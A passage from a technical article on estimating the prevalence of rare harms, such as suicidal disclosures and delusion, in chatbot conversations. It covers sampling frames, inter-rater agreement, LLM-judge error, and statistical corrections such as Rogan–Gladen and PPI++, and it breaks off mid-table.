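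Another design uses a language model to label every interaction and people to label a random sample of them. The estimators correct the model's average label by the average difference between the human and model labels in that sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that this can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction R², the squared correlation between the human and model labels. With an R² of 0.7 and model ratings of 2,000 items, about 65 human ratings give an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings alone would.

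For rare events, R² is usually low even if the judge seems accurate. R² is roughly sensitivity times precision, which is only about 0.08 for the judge in the million-conversation example. If people read flagged and unflagged conversations at the same rate, that judge would save them at most 8% of the work. Most of the saving has to come from reading flagged conversations at a higher rate.

### Conversations outside the sampling frame

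The *sampling frame* is the set of units that have some chance of selection. A confidence interval describes only the traffic inside it. If a fraction f of the traffic lies outside, the overall prevalence is:

(1 − f) × prevalence inside + f × prevalence outside

Suppose the frame leaves out 20% of conversations, and cases are five times as common in those conversations as in the rest. The overall prevalence is then 1.8 times the prevalence inside the frame, and a larger sample from the same frame won't reveal the difference.

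The sampling frame that Chatterji and colleagues used excludes logged-out users, users who opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions may matter little for ordinary use, which was their subject, but they could matter a great deal for rare harms. Someone who describes a suicide plan may log out first or delete the conversation afterward, and a company may already have banned the people who most persistently ask for help with weapons. Nobody can tell from the remaining traffic how large these effects are.

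Opt-outs also differ between companies. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, OpenAI and Anthropic used consumer conversations for training unless users opted out, while Google excluded the prompts of paying users. Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out and for up to five years otherwise. A sample drawn months later could therefore miss the conversations of users who opted out, even if the company's rules allowed researchers to include them.

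*Business and API traffic.* The usage figures in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) cover consumer plans but not enterprise or education products. If employees rarely discuss a personal crisis on a work account, the rate of such conversations will be higher on consumer plans than across all traffic. The rate in API traffic, which reaches the model through other companies' software, is harder to predict. API traffic can include invoice processing and companion apps, and the company that runs the model may not know how many people are behind the requests.

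Analysts often drop very short conversations because many contain only a greeting or an abandoned question. But a minimum length also excludes conversations in which a user types one sentence about wanting to die, reads the reply and leaves. Reviewing a small random sample of the short conversations would show whether it is safe to drop them.

A screener that works well in English may give low scores to crises in other languages, which puts them in the stratum that labellers sample least. Making each major language its own stratum helps, but a small stratum will still have few labels. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* describes a monthly global sample of 100,000 messages and cautions that finer breakdowns are more variable. A language with 1% of the traffic would have about 1,000 messages in such a sample, and finding no crises among them would only put their prevalence in that language below 0.3%.

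Assigning each user a single language can hide cases too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* uses the language each person writes the most messages in. Someone who writes mostly in English for work but talks about a bereavement in Spanish would count as an English speaker.

*Unusual weeks.* The same analysis calculates its shares of users from people active in the seven days before each month begins, which for January means 25 to 31 December. Holidays, exam periods and news of a celebrity's suicide could all change what people write, so a rate from one week may not hold for the year. Drawing days at random from the whole period avoids relying on a single week, but it won't remove odd bursts of traffic, such as the huge spikes in daily conversations that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found late in the WildChat data.

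Public collections have another problem, because people choose to be in them. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot after agreeing to have their conversations collected and shared (*WildChat*, 2024). They didn't need an account, which may have encouraged some people to write freely, but others would not discuss a suicide plan in a conversation that strangers might read. Researchers can use the collection to see what disclosures look like, but not to estimate how common they are in production traffic.

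User feedback and reports are even less suitable for estimating prevalence. If a company receives 200 reports of dangerous advice in a week, users may have reported 20% of 1,000 cases or 2% of 10,000. The reporting rate can also change when the company moves the report button or a newspaper covers the subject. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using such reporting rates to assign frequencies to side effects. Reports are still useful for discovering kinds of harm that the definition or the screener missed.

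### Sampling the model's outputs

Some methods for studying rare events in language models sample the model's possible answers to a given prompt. Ordinary sampling might take a million replies to measure a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have a model write many replies to one prompt in parallel. At intervals, their algorithm groups the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. It copies replies in the unlikely but dangerous groups and discards some in the crowded harmless ones, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The final weights of the harmful replies add up to an unbiased estimate of their probability.

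In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) push sampling towards unusual text and then reweight the results. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, measuring how often it produced text that was very hard to read.

Both methods answer a different question from prevalence. They estimate the chance of a bad reply to a particular prompt, whereas the rate of bad replies in live traffic also depends on how often users send each prompt:

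rate of bad replies = sum over all prompts of (share of traffic × chance of a bad reply)

A prompt that draws a bad reply once in 1,000 attempts but makes up only a millionth of the traffic adds one bad reply per billion messages. A group of prompts that draws a bad reply once in 100,000 attempts but makes up a tenth of the traffic adds 1,000 per billion. Finding those shares still requires a sample of real traffic. Sampling the model's replies can't estimate how often events on the user's side occur, such as a disclosure of suicidal intent, because they appear in the user's messages.

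## Labelling conversations with people and with models

Once estimators have drawn a sample, someone has to decide which conversations in it are cases. People label a small part, a language model usually labels the rest, and estimators check the model's labels against the human ones.

### How people make reference labels

Reference labelling starts with a *codebook*, which defines each label and gives examples. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, wrote one for the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. It has 28 labels, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. Each label has up to 12 examples that fit or don't fit, with reasons. The team began with 53 labels. Over three rounds, they labelled messages by hand, compared the results with a language model's labels,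 and rewrote the definitions where the two disagreed.

Raters then practise on material that won't count towards the result. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, set aside three of their 19 test prompts for practice and reworded the criteria on which raters agreed poorly. Raters' standards can drift once the real labelling begins. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations and measured their agreement after every 30.

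Raters should work blinded, seeing neither each other's labels nor the classifier's. A rater who knows the classifier flagged a conversation may look for a reason to agree. Commonly, two raters label each conversation and a third person, the adjudicator, settles any disagreement. In the audit by Stamatis and colleagues, two clinicians disagreed on 11 of 343 conversations, and another psychologist settled those.

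The second rater matters because people make false positives too. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a rater who wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 1,000 would record about ten false cases for every real one, much like the judge in the million-conversation example. If two such raters made their mistakes independently, they would both wrongly mark only about one harmless conversation in a million. But they would disagree on about 2,000 others in that million, which would go to the adjudicator. If the adjudicator got 5% of those wrong, there would still be about 100 false cases, as many as real ones.

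### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of whether raters agree is *percent agreement*, the share of units to which both give the same label. It is nearly useless for rare events. Suppose two raters label 10,000 conversations:

| | Rater B: case | Rater B: not a case |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: case | 5 | 50 |
| Rater A: not a case | 50 | 9,895 |

The two raters agree on 9,900 of the 10,000 conversations, or 99%. But at least one of them flagged 105 conversations as cases, and both flagged only five of those. They would also report the same prevalence, 0.55%, even though they flagged almost entirely different conversations.

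*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each handed out the same number of labels at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here each rater labels 0.55% of conversations "case", so chance agreement is 0.0055² + 0.9945², or about 98.9%. Kappa is then (0.9900 − 0.9891) / (1 − 0.9891), or about 0.09. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the conventional scale that Reese and colleagues use, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to three or more raters, and 0 and 1 mean the same thing there.

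The same thing happens with real labels. Moore and colleagues had human raters and a language model check 20 messages for claims by the chatbot that other people admired the user. The model flagged two messages, and the majority of the human raters flagged none. The model's accuracy was therefore 90%, but its kappa was zero.

Kappa depends on how common cases are in the test set, so it doesn't carry over from one set to another. The clinicians in the audit by Stamatis and colleagues agreed on 97% of conversations, slightly less than the imaginary raters above. But nearly a quarter of the conversations they reviewed were real cases, so their kappa would be about 0.9 if each said yes about as often as the other. Publishing all four cells of the table lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

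### When the experts disagree

Low agreement can mean that there is no single true count to estimate. Moore and colleagues had three people label each of 280 randomly drawn messages, ten for each of the 28 labels. All three said the label applied to 13 messages, two said so for another 12, and only one said so for another 22. The rate is 4.6% if a case needs all three votes, 8.9% if it needs at least two, and 16.8% if one is enough. A larger sample would make each of these rates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

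Raters disagree more on some labels than others. On 20 messages each, the three raters reached a kappa of 0.86 for a user's suicidal thoughts but only 0.53 for a user's delusional beliefs. A published rate of delusion therefore depends much more on who did the labelling than a published rate of suicidal thoughts does.

Clinicians also disagree about what a good answer looks like. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, three clinicians split two to one on 25% of ratings. In the most common disagreement, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it as having a high potential for harm, which are the two ends of the scale. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

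An adjudicator turns the raters' disagreements into a single set of labels, which can make the truth look more settled than it is. Some disagreements are slips that a second look resolves. Others arise because the definition allows two readings or the transcript doesn't contain enough information. Researchers should therefore keep the original votes and publish the rate under more than one voting rule. Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. On one message, all three raters rejected a label that the language model had applied, and Moore and colleagues later thought the model was perhaps right.

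### The screener and the judge

Machine labelling usually takes several steps. A screener scores every unit and discards those with low scores. An LLM judge reads the rest and gives either a verdict or a score, which a threshold converts to a yes or no. Some teams run the judge several times and take a vote.

Akpinar and colleagues built a chain of this kind to detect risky behaviour in chatbot replies. Their screener is a simple statistical model that works from a numerical summary of the reply's text. They set its threshold to the highest value that still caught at least 90% of the cases in a development set. The judge then labels each remaining reply three times, and the final label is the majority vote. On ordinary conversations from WildChat, the screener cut the number of calls to the judge by 97%.

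The saving costs some recall, because the chain finds a case only if every step passes it:

recall of the chain = screener's recall × judge's recall on the cases that the screener passed

Suppose the screener catches 90% of cases, the judge catches 85%, and their misses are independent. Of 1,000 true cases, the screener misses 100. The judge receives the other 900 and misses 135, which leaves 765. The chain's recall is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.77, lower than that of either part.

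The loss is smaller if the screener and the judge tend to miss the same cases. With these figures, the chain's recall could be as high as 0.85, if the judge would have missed everything the screener dropped, or as low as 0.75, if their misses never overlapped. In the tests by Akpinar and colleagues, the judge alone found 77.9% of cases and the whole chain found 76.1%. Multiplying the judge's recall by the screener's 90% target would give about 70%, so the two probably missed many of the same cases.

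A case that the screener drops never reaches any later check, so using a better judge, running the same judge more times or having a clinician review every flag won't recover it. If estimators test the judge only on conversations that passed the screener, they will measure a recall of 85% and may report it as the recall of the whole system. Only the random audit of low-scoring conversations can reveal the cases that the screener dropped.

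The judge's threshold also affects the count. Moore and colleagues had their judge score each message from 0 to 10 and counted scores of seven or more for most labels. They set the threshold at nine for labels about self-harm and violence, which reduces false flags but increases misses. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users, also sets a separate threshold for each label. Analysts can use any threshold whose error rates they have measured, but changing it between reports will change the flag rate even if the traffic stays the same.

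### Repeated runs and votes

A language model can give different verdicts on the same text. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested a model judge with its version fixed and its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The judge compared two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, and its verdict changed at least once on ten of the prompts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual outcomes changed when the same comparison was run again.

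Both experiments asked the judge to choose between two answers, and the second used two closely matched models, so yes-or-no labelling may be steadier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that one automated grader changed its verdict over five runs on 2.9% of items in a chemistry dataset, all of them items to which it gave a probability close to 50%. Most production conversations are far from the threshold for suicidal intent, so a judge will rarely change its verdict on them. Its verdicts will change mainly on borderline conversations, which can be a large share of the few it flags.

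Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces this kind of error. If a judge has an 85% chance of flagging a given case on each run, and the runs are independent, a majority of three runs will flag it 94% of the time. A false flag that comes up on one run in 1,000 will win a majority about three times in a million. Close calls can take many runs to settle. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each conversation.

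But voting doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. If it always flags 85% of the cases and never flags the other 15%, 100 runs will find no more cases than one run. The results from Bentley and colleagues suggest that most of a judge's disagreement with clinicians comes from such repeated mistakes. Each of their four judges gave labels that agreed across five runs at an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98, but agreed with the clinicians' consensus at only 0.77 to 0.82. A more consistent judge isn't necessarily a better one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the judge that repeated itself exactly 97.3% of the time matched human ratings less well than one that did so 92.3% of the time.

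Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Reese and colleagues took a majority vote of three models and got a kappa of 0.74 against human labels, while the best of the three scored 0.75 by itself. Models share training data, so they may all mistake a novelist's dialogue for a real crisis. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, the votes alone are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%, however many models vote. Only an outside check, such as a comparison with reference labels, can narrow that range.

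### What changes a judge's error rates

A judge's error rates belong to a particular prompt and model version, used on a particular kind of conversation.

The wording of the prompt determines how the judge treats borderline cases. Moore and colleagues revised their prompt many times before their judge could tell role-play from what users believed. Reese and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which judges of mental-health conversations barely agreed with people. They suggest that its criteria were too broad and its ten-point scale too fine, and they used narrow yes-or-no questions instead.

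Changing the model can matter as much as changing the prompt. Reese and colleagues gave three judges identical criteria and got kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75. *Behind Aggregate Scores* found that switching judges moved the overall score by up to four points, while rerunning the same judge moved it by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The model can also change unnoticed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the "latest" version of a grader in its main runs and didn't record which version answered. Anyone who does the same when estimating a harm rate can't rule out that a change in the flag rate came from a model update.

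A judge's agreement with clinicians can also depend on which chatbot is under review. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, one judge's agreement with clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3. The gap is uncertain because there were only 30 conversations with each chatbot. Still, a judge that works well on a company's current chatbot may do worse on the next one.

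A judge that reads only the last few messages of a long conversation will miss a plan that the user described an hour earlier. A judge that reads the whole conversation can still assign the wrong category of harm. In *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), a classifier named the right kind of medical risk 95.5% of the time on the first turn but 48.5% on the fourth, although it rarely mistook a harmful request for a harmless one. Errors like this would distort the rate for each category more than the total rate.

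Much less evidence exists for languages other than English. Moore and colleagues left out logs in other languages, and Akpinar and colleagues drew only English conversations from WildChat. A judge, like a screener, may do worse in other languages, and an error rate measured on English text won't show whether it does. A company that counts cases worldwide needs reference labels in each of its major languages.

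### How well judges match people

Four recent studies compared LLM judges with people on suicide, self-harm or delusion. The last two columns give kappa or alpha:

| Study | What the judge labelled | Test material | Agreement among people | Judge against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Safety of a chatbot's behaviour towards users at risk of suicide | 450 ratings of 90 simulated conversations | 0.77 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
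| Reese and colleagues | Safety of replies to users with psychosis | 448 judgments of 64 replies to written prompts | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| Moore and colleagues | 28 labels, including delusion and self-harm | 560 real messages | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 600 random real conversations | – | 0.70 (calculated from their counts) |

The best judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, but they aren't accurate enough to count rare events without correction. The judges tested by Bentley and colleagues missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that clinicians rated as having a high potential for harm. Both this study and the one by Reese and colleagues concern the chatbot's behaviour, so their scores don't measure how well a judge would recognise a user in crisis.

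Stamatis and colleagues tested their judge's sensitivity on a random sample of real traffic. The judge flagged all six confirmed cases in the sample, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

The evidence on delusion is even thinner. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used a judge to label about 390,000 messages. They report that it found 80% of the user messages that people considered delusional and that 67% of its flags were correct. Moore and colleagues list the same scores for this label, based on only 20 messages. The judge found eight of the ten delusional messages and raised four false flags. With only ten cases, its true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

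### How validation misleads

A judge can look much better on a validation set than it will be in use, often because harmful conversations make up a far larger share of the set than of live traffic. Precision falls as harmful conversations get rarer, so precision measured on a balanced set, in which half of the conversations are harmful, overstates the judge's precision on live traffic.

The way test cases are chosen can also inflate recall. For each label, Moore and colleagues tested ten messages that the judge had flagged and ten random ones. The judge's recall was 96% over the whole set but 76% (19 of 25 cases) on the random messages alone. Recall is higher over the whole set because the flagged half adds many cases that the judge found and hardly any that it missed. The random half better indicates how the judge would perform across the logs. In that half, the judge flagged 49 messages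 while the human majority found 25 cases, so an uncorrected flag rate would have been about double the rate that people found.

Synthetic cases tend to be too easy or too uniform. Reese and colleagues had a language model rewrite case descriptions from psychology papers as first-person messages, and Bentley and colleagues had language models play the users. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average. The judge agreed with clinicians more closely when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts openly, so testing it mostly on plain statements would make it look better at handling hints than it is.

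A screener can perform much worse on real text than on synthetic text. The one that Akpinar and colleagues trained on generated conversations had a precision of 76% on held-out generated conversations. On real Replika conversations, its precision was about 38%, although that figure comes from a small sample and covers only six of the eight behaviours.

Checking just the flagged items takes little work, but it measures only precision. Moore and colleagues reread all 81 messages that their judge had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. That is a good count of the true cases among the flags, but only a lower bound on the number in the logs, because nobody reread the messages the judge had not flagged. The logs contain about 180,000 user messages. If one in every 5,000 of these was a suicidal message that the judge missed, there would be another 36 cases, and the true count would be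 about 50% higher.

A single accuracy figure hides differences between labels. The judge used by Moore and colleagues was right 77.9% of the time overall, but people confirmed nine out of ten of its flags for a user's loneliness and only three out of ten of its flags for a chatbot encouraging self-harm. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when the event is rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a judge that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

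Scores are also too high if estimators test a prompt on the same conversations they used to improve it. Akpinar and colleagues avoided this by keeping 30% of their human-labelled replies for the final test. A set meant to support a prevalence estimate also needs a lot of ordinary traffic. By the rule of three, showing that a judge's false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random harmless conversations with no false flags.

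## Correcting the count for classifier error

A flag rate includes the judge's false flags and leaves out the cases it misses. There are several ways to correct for both errors with a calibration set. All of them give the same answer with perfect inputs, but they need different human labels, and each relies on a different property being the same in the calibration set and the live traffic.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

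In the formulas below, θ is the prevalence, p is the flag rate (not the prevalence, as in the sampling formulas), Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the cases and a share 1 − Sp of the non-cases, so the flag rate is:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

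θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, which is the flag rate the judge would have if there were no cases. The denominator is the share of cases the judge flags minus the false-positive rate. In the million-conversation example, the flag rate was 0.1095% and the false-positive rate was 0.1%. Dividing the difference, 0.0095%, by 0.949 gives the true prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

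Now suppose we don't know the error rates and have to measure them. A judge flags 0.20% of live conversations. In the calibration set, it flags 90 of 100 cases, a sensitivity of 90%, and five of 5,000 non-cases, a specificity of 99.9%. The estimated prevalence is (0.002 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 0.11%, so about half of the live flags are false.

The variance of this estimate has three terms:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

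Here n is the number of live conversations that the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-cases and cases in the calibration set. The first term comes from sampling the live traffic, the second from uncertainty about specificity, and the third from uncertainty about sensitivity. For a rare event, (1 − θ)² is almost 1 and θ² is tiny, so uncertainty about specificity adds far more to the variance than uncertainty about sensitivity. In the example, if the judge labels a million live conversations, the specificity term makes up 98% of the variance.

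Having the judge read more traffic therefore hardly narrows the 95% interval. Even with unlimited traffic, it would run from about 0.01% to 0.21%, because the false-positive rate is still estimated from five false flags. If the true specificity were 99.8%, false flags would account for the whole flag rate and the estimate would be zero. A judge with that specificity would still flag five or fewer of 5,000 non-cases about 7% of the time.

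Reducing the margin of error to a tenth of the estimate would take about 380,000 non-cases. People could reach the same margin without the judge by labelling about 345,000 random conversations. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. For a rare event and a judge with 90% sensitivity, the false-positive rate has to be below about 72% of the prevalence, but in the example it is 90% of the prevalence.

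Human labels alone can also work better when the event is common. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

### An interval for small counts

The interval from 0.01% to 0.21% assumes that errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation with only five false flags. Lee and colleagues instead use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed for medical tests. For 95% confidence, estimators calculate it as follows:

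1. Add about 1.9 flagged and 1.9 unflagged conversations to the live sample (half of 1.96² each).
2. Add one flagged and one unflagged conversation to the calibration cases, and do the same for the non-cases.
3. Recalculate θ and its variance from the adjusted counts.
4. Shift the centre by 2 × 1.96² × [θ Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − θ) Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀], which is usually a tiny amount.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors to either side, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%.

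In the example, five false flags in 5,000 become six in 5,002, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. The centre of the interval falls to 0.09%, and the interval runs from zero to about 0.20%, so the data are compatible with no cases. If the true rates are those in the example, the simple interval contains the true prevalence for only about 87% of possible calibration sets, compared with about 95% for the Lang–Reiczigel interval.

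A survey of antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It found 50 positive tests among 3,300 people, but the test had given two false positives on 401 blood samples from before the pandemic. The preprint concluded that infections were more than 50 times the official count, and other researchers questioned its intervals. In *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021) calculated a prevalence of 1.2%, with a standard 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.2%. In their simulations, such intervals contained the true prevalence only about 90% of the time. The usual bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies, did no better.

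DiCiccio and colleagues also tried a cautious method called projection, which calculates an exact interval for each of the three inputs and takes the lowest and highest prevalence they allow. It gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.8%. In simulations, its intervals contained the true prevalence almost every time, but they were about 46% longer on average. Reliable intervals are harder to get when the event is rarer. In the simulations in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), most of the intervals worked at a prevalence of 10%, but only two worked satisfactorily at 0.4%.

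Estimators who can choose the mix of their calibration set should mostly collect non-cases. The approximate rule that Lee and colleagues give is:

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)) × m₁

In the example, this means about 50 non-cases for each case, the ratio of 5,000 to 100 used here.

### Negative estimates

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative whenever the measured false-positive rate is higher than the flag rate, which can happen by chance. With the judge from the million-conversation example and a true prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about 38% of calibration sets with 5,000 non-cases would give a negative estimate.

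Analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero. This is harmless for a single figure published with an interval, but it biases any average of several estimates upward. If analysts remeasured the false-positive rate each week in that situation and replaced each negative estimate with zero, their estimates would average about 0.025%, two and a half times the true prevalence. They should average the original estimates, including the negative ones, and replace the result with zero only if it is negative.

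A strongly negative estimate usually means the calibration set doesn't resemble the live traffic. If a judge flags 5% of the harmless conversations in a laboratory set but only 0.2% of live conversations, the 5% rate doesn't apply to live traffic.

### Youden's J

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, Se + Sp − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags cases and non-cases at the same rate. When J is 0, the flag rate carries no information about prevalence, and the formula divides by zero.

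Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. If the live false-positive rate is 0.05 percentage points higher than in the calibration set, the estimate is too high by about 0.06 points when J is 0.9, and by about 0.17 points when J is 0.3. Fiedler (2026) recommends in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that J be checked and reported before a corrected estimate is trusted. In one of his tests, a judge marked a small model's answers to biology questions, and J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. That judge may have done no better than chance, in which case no correction could make its estimate reliable.

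A high J isn't enough when the event is rare, though, because J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. With a prevalence of 0.11%, unlimited live traffic and the example's calibration set of 5,000 non-cases and 100 cases, three judges compare as follows:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Standard error of the estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.89 | 0.16 |
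| 90% | 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The last judge has by far the lowest J, but it gives the most precise estimate. The first two have almost the same J, although one raises ten times as many false flags as the other.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The company chooses prompts for its LLM judge that minimise the false-positive rate while keeping recall above a set level.

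### Using precision and recall instead

Estimators can avoid measuring specificity by having people read the flagged conversations. The flag rate times precision is the share of traffic that the judge flags correctly. Dividing by recall (another name for sensitivity) then adds the cases that it missed:

θ = flag rate × precision / recall

Suppose people read 400 randomly chosen flags from the example and confirm 200. Precision is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 55%. If recall is 90%, prevalence is 0.11%, with an interval of about 0.10% to 0.12%. The Rogan–Gladen interval from 5,000 non-cases was about nine times as wide.

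The gain comes from reading the flagged conversations, where the false flags are. About 200 of the 400 flags are false, while 5,000 random non-cases contain only about five false flags.

The narrow interval depends on knowing the recall, however, and an audit of flagged conversations gives no information about it. The same audit gives very different answers if recall is lower:

| Recall | Estimated prevalence | Interval from the precision audit alone |
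|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.10% to 0.12% |
| 70% | 0.14% | 0.13% to 0.16% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 0.18% to 0.22% |
| 30% | 0.33% | 0.30% to 0.37% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate depends on recall just as much. If the judge's recall were 50%, the estimate would also be 0.20%. But once an audit has established the number of false flags, recall becomes the main source of uncertainty.

Measuring recall requires cases that were found without using the judge. If the judge flags 90 of 100 known cases, the interval for recall is 82% to 95%. That interval applies to live traffic only if the known cases are as hard to recognise as the live ones, and invented or openly stated cases tend to be easier.

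The alternative is to read random unflagged conversations. If people read 5,000 and find no cases, then by the rule of three, missed cases could make up as much as 0.06% of traffic. Adding the 0.10% that the judge flagged correctly, prevalence is up to 0.16% and recall is at least about 62%. To show that recall is at least 90%, people would have to read about 27,000 unflagged conversations without finding a case.

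Pooling the two audits into one table gives misleading error rates. Wu and Resnick (2024) warn in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that choosing items by their classifier score distorts the error rates in the labelled sample. Suppose the 5,000 unflagged conversations include one missed case. In the pooled table, the judge flags 200 of 201 cases and 200 of 5,199 non-cases, so its sensitivity appears to be over 99% and its specificity only 96%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would then be about −4%. Weighting each audit by the share of traffic it represents removes the distortion.

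Precision also depends on how broadly auditors define harm. Dobi and colleagues report that false flags at Pinterest are typically borderline cases and rarely harmless content. If the same is true of chatbots, a slightly broader definition of harm could turn many false flags into true ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

A third method is the design described earlier, in which the judge labels all the traffic and people also label a random sample of it, which serves as the calibration set. It is known as *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

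θ = h + λ × (p_live − p_cal)

Here h is the share of the calibration sample that people mark as cases, p_cal is the judge's flag rate on that sample, and p_live is its flag rate on the rest of the traffic. If p_cal is higher than p_live, the sample probably contains too many cases by chance, so the formula adjusts h downward.

For example, suppose people find six cases among 5,000 random conversations (0.12%) and the judge flags 13 of the same 5,000 (0.26%). Its flag rate on live traffic is 0.20%. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.12% + 0.5 × (0.20% − 0.26%), or 0.09%.

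The estimate ignores the judge when λ is 0 and equals the original PPI estimate when λ is 1. PPI++ sets λ to minimise the estimate's variance. When the judge has labelled far more traffic than people have, the best λ is the judge's precision minus the share of cases among the conversations it leaves unflagged. In the example this is about 0.5. If the judge is useless, λ will be near 0 and the estimate will be about as good as one from human labels alone.

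For rare events, the difficulty is the random sample. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 5,000 conversations contain only five cases on average, and about one sample in eight contains two or fewer. If there are five and the judge finds them all, the interval for its sensitivity still runs from 48% to 100%. With the example's error rates, 5,000 random human labels and unlimited judge labels, the standard formulas give these margins around an estimate of 0.11%:

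| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.09 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | ±0.09 |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.5) | ±0.07 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.10 |

PPI doesn't improve the estimate here because the judge's mistakes are about as common as the harmful cases. PPI++ does better, but its margin of error is still more than half the estimate. These formulas are also only approximate with so few cases.

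Two proofs in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explain the order in the table. With a large random calibration set and an imperfect judge, Rogan–Gladen always has a higher variance than PPI. For yes-or-no labels, a well-tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can reach with the same data.

The difference can be much larger than in this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one model's answers to another's, using 10% of the human votes, or about 40 to 50, for calibration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. But the true rates were close to 50%, and the judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's variance grows with 1/J², so its intervals are wide when J is that low. The example's judge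 has a J of 0.9, so Rogan–Gladen loses much less precision there.

### When calibration and live data differ

These efficiency results assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the traffic. Often it isn't, because estimators added extra cases or labelled it months earlier. Each method then needs something different to have stayed the same:

| Method | What must match between calibration and live data |
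|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity |
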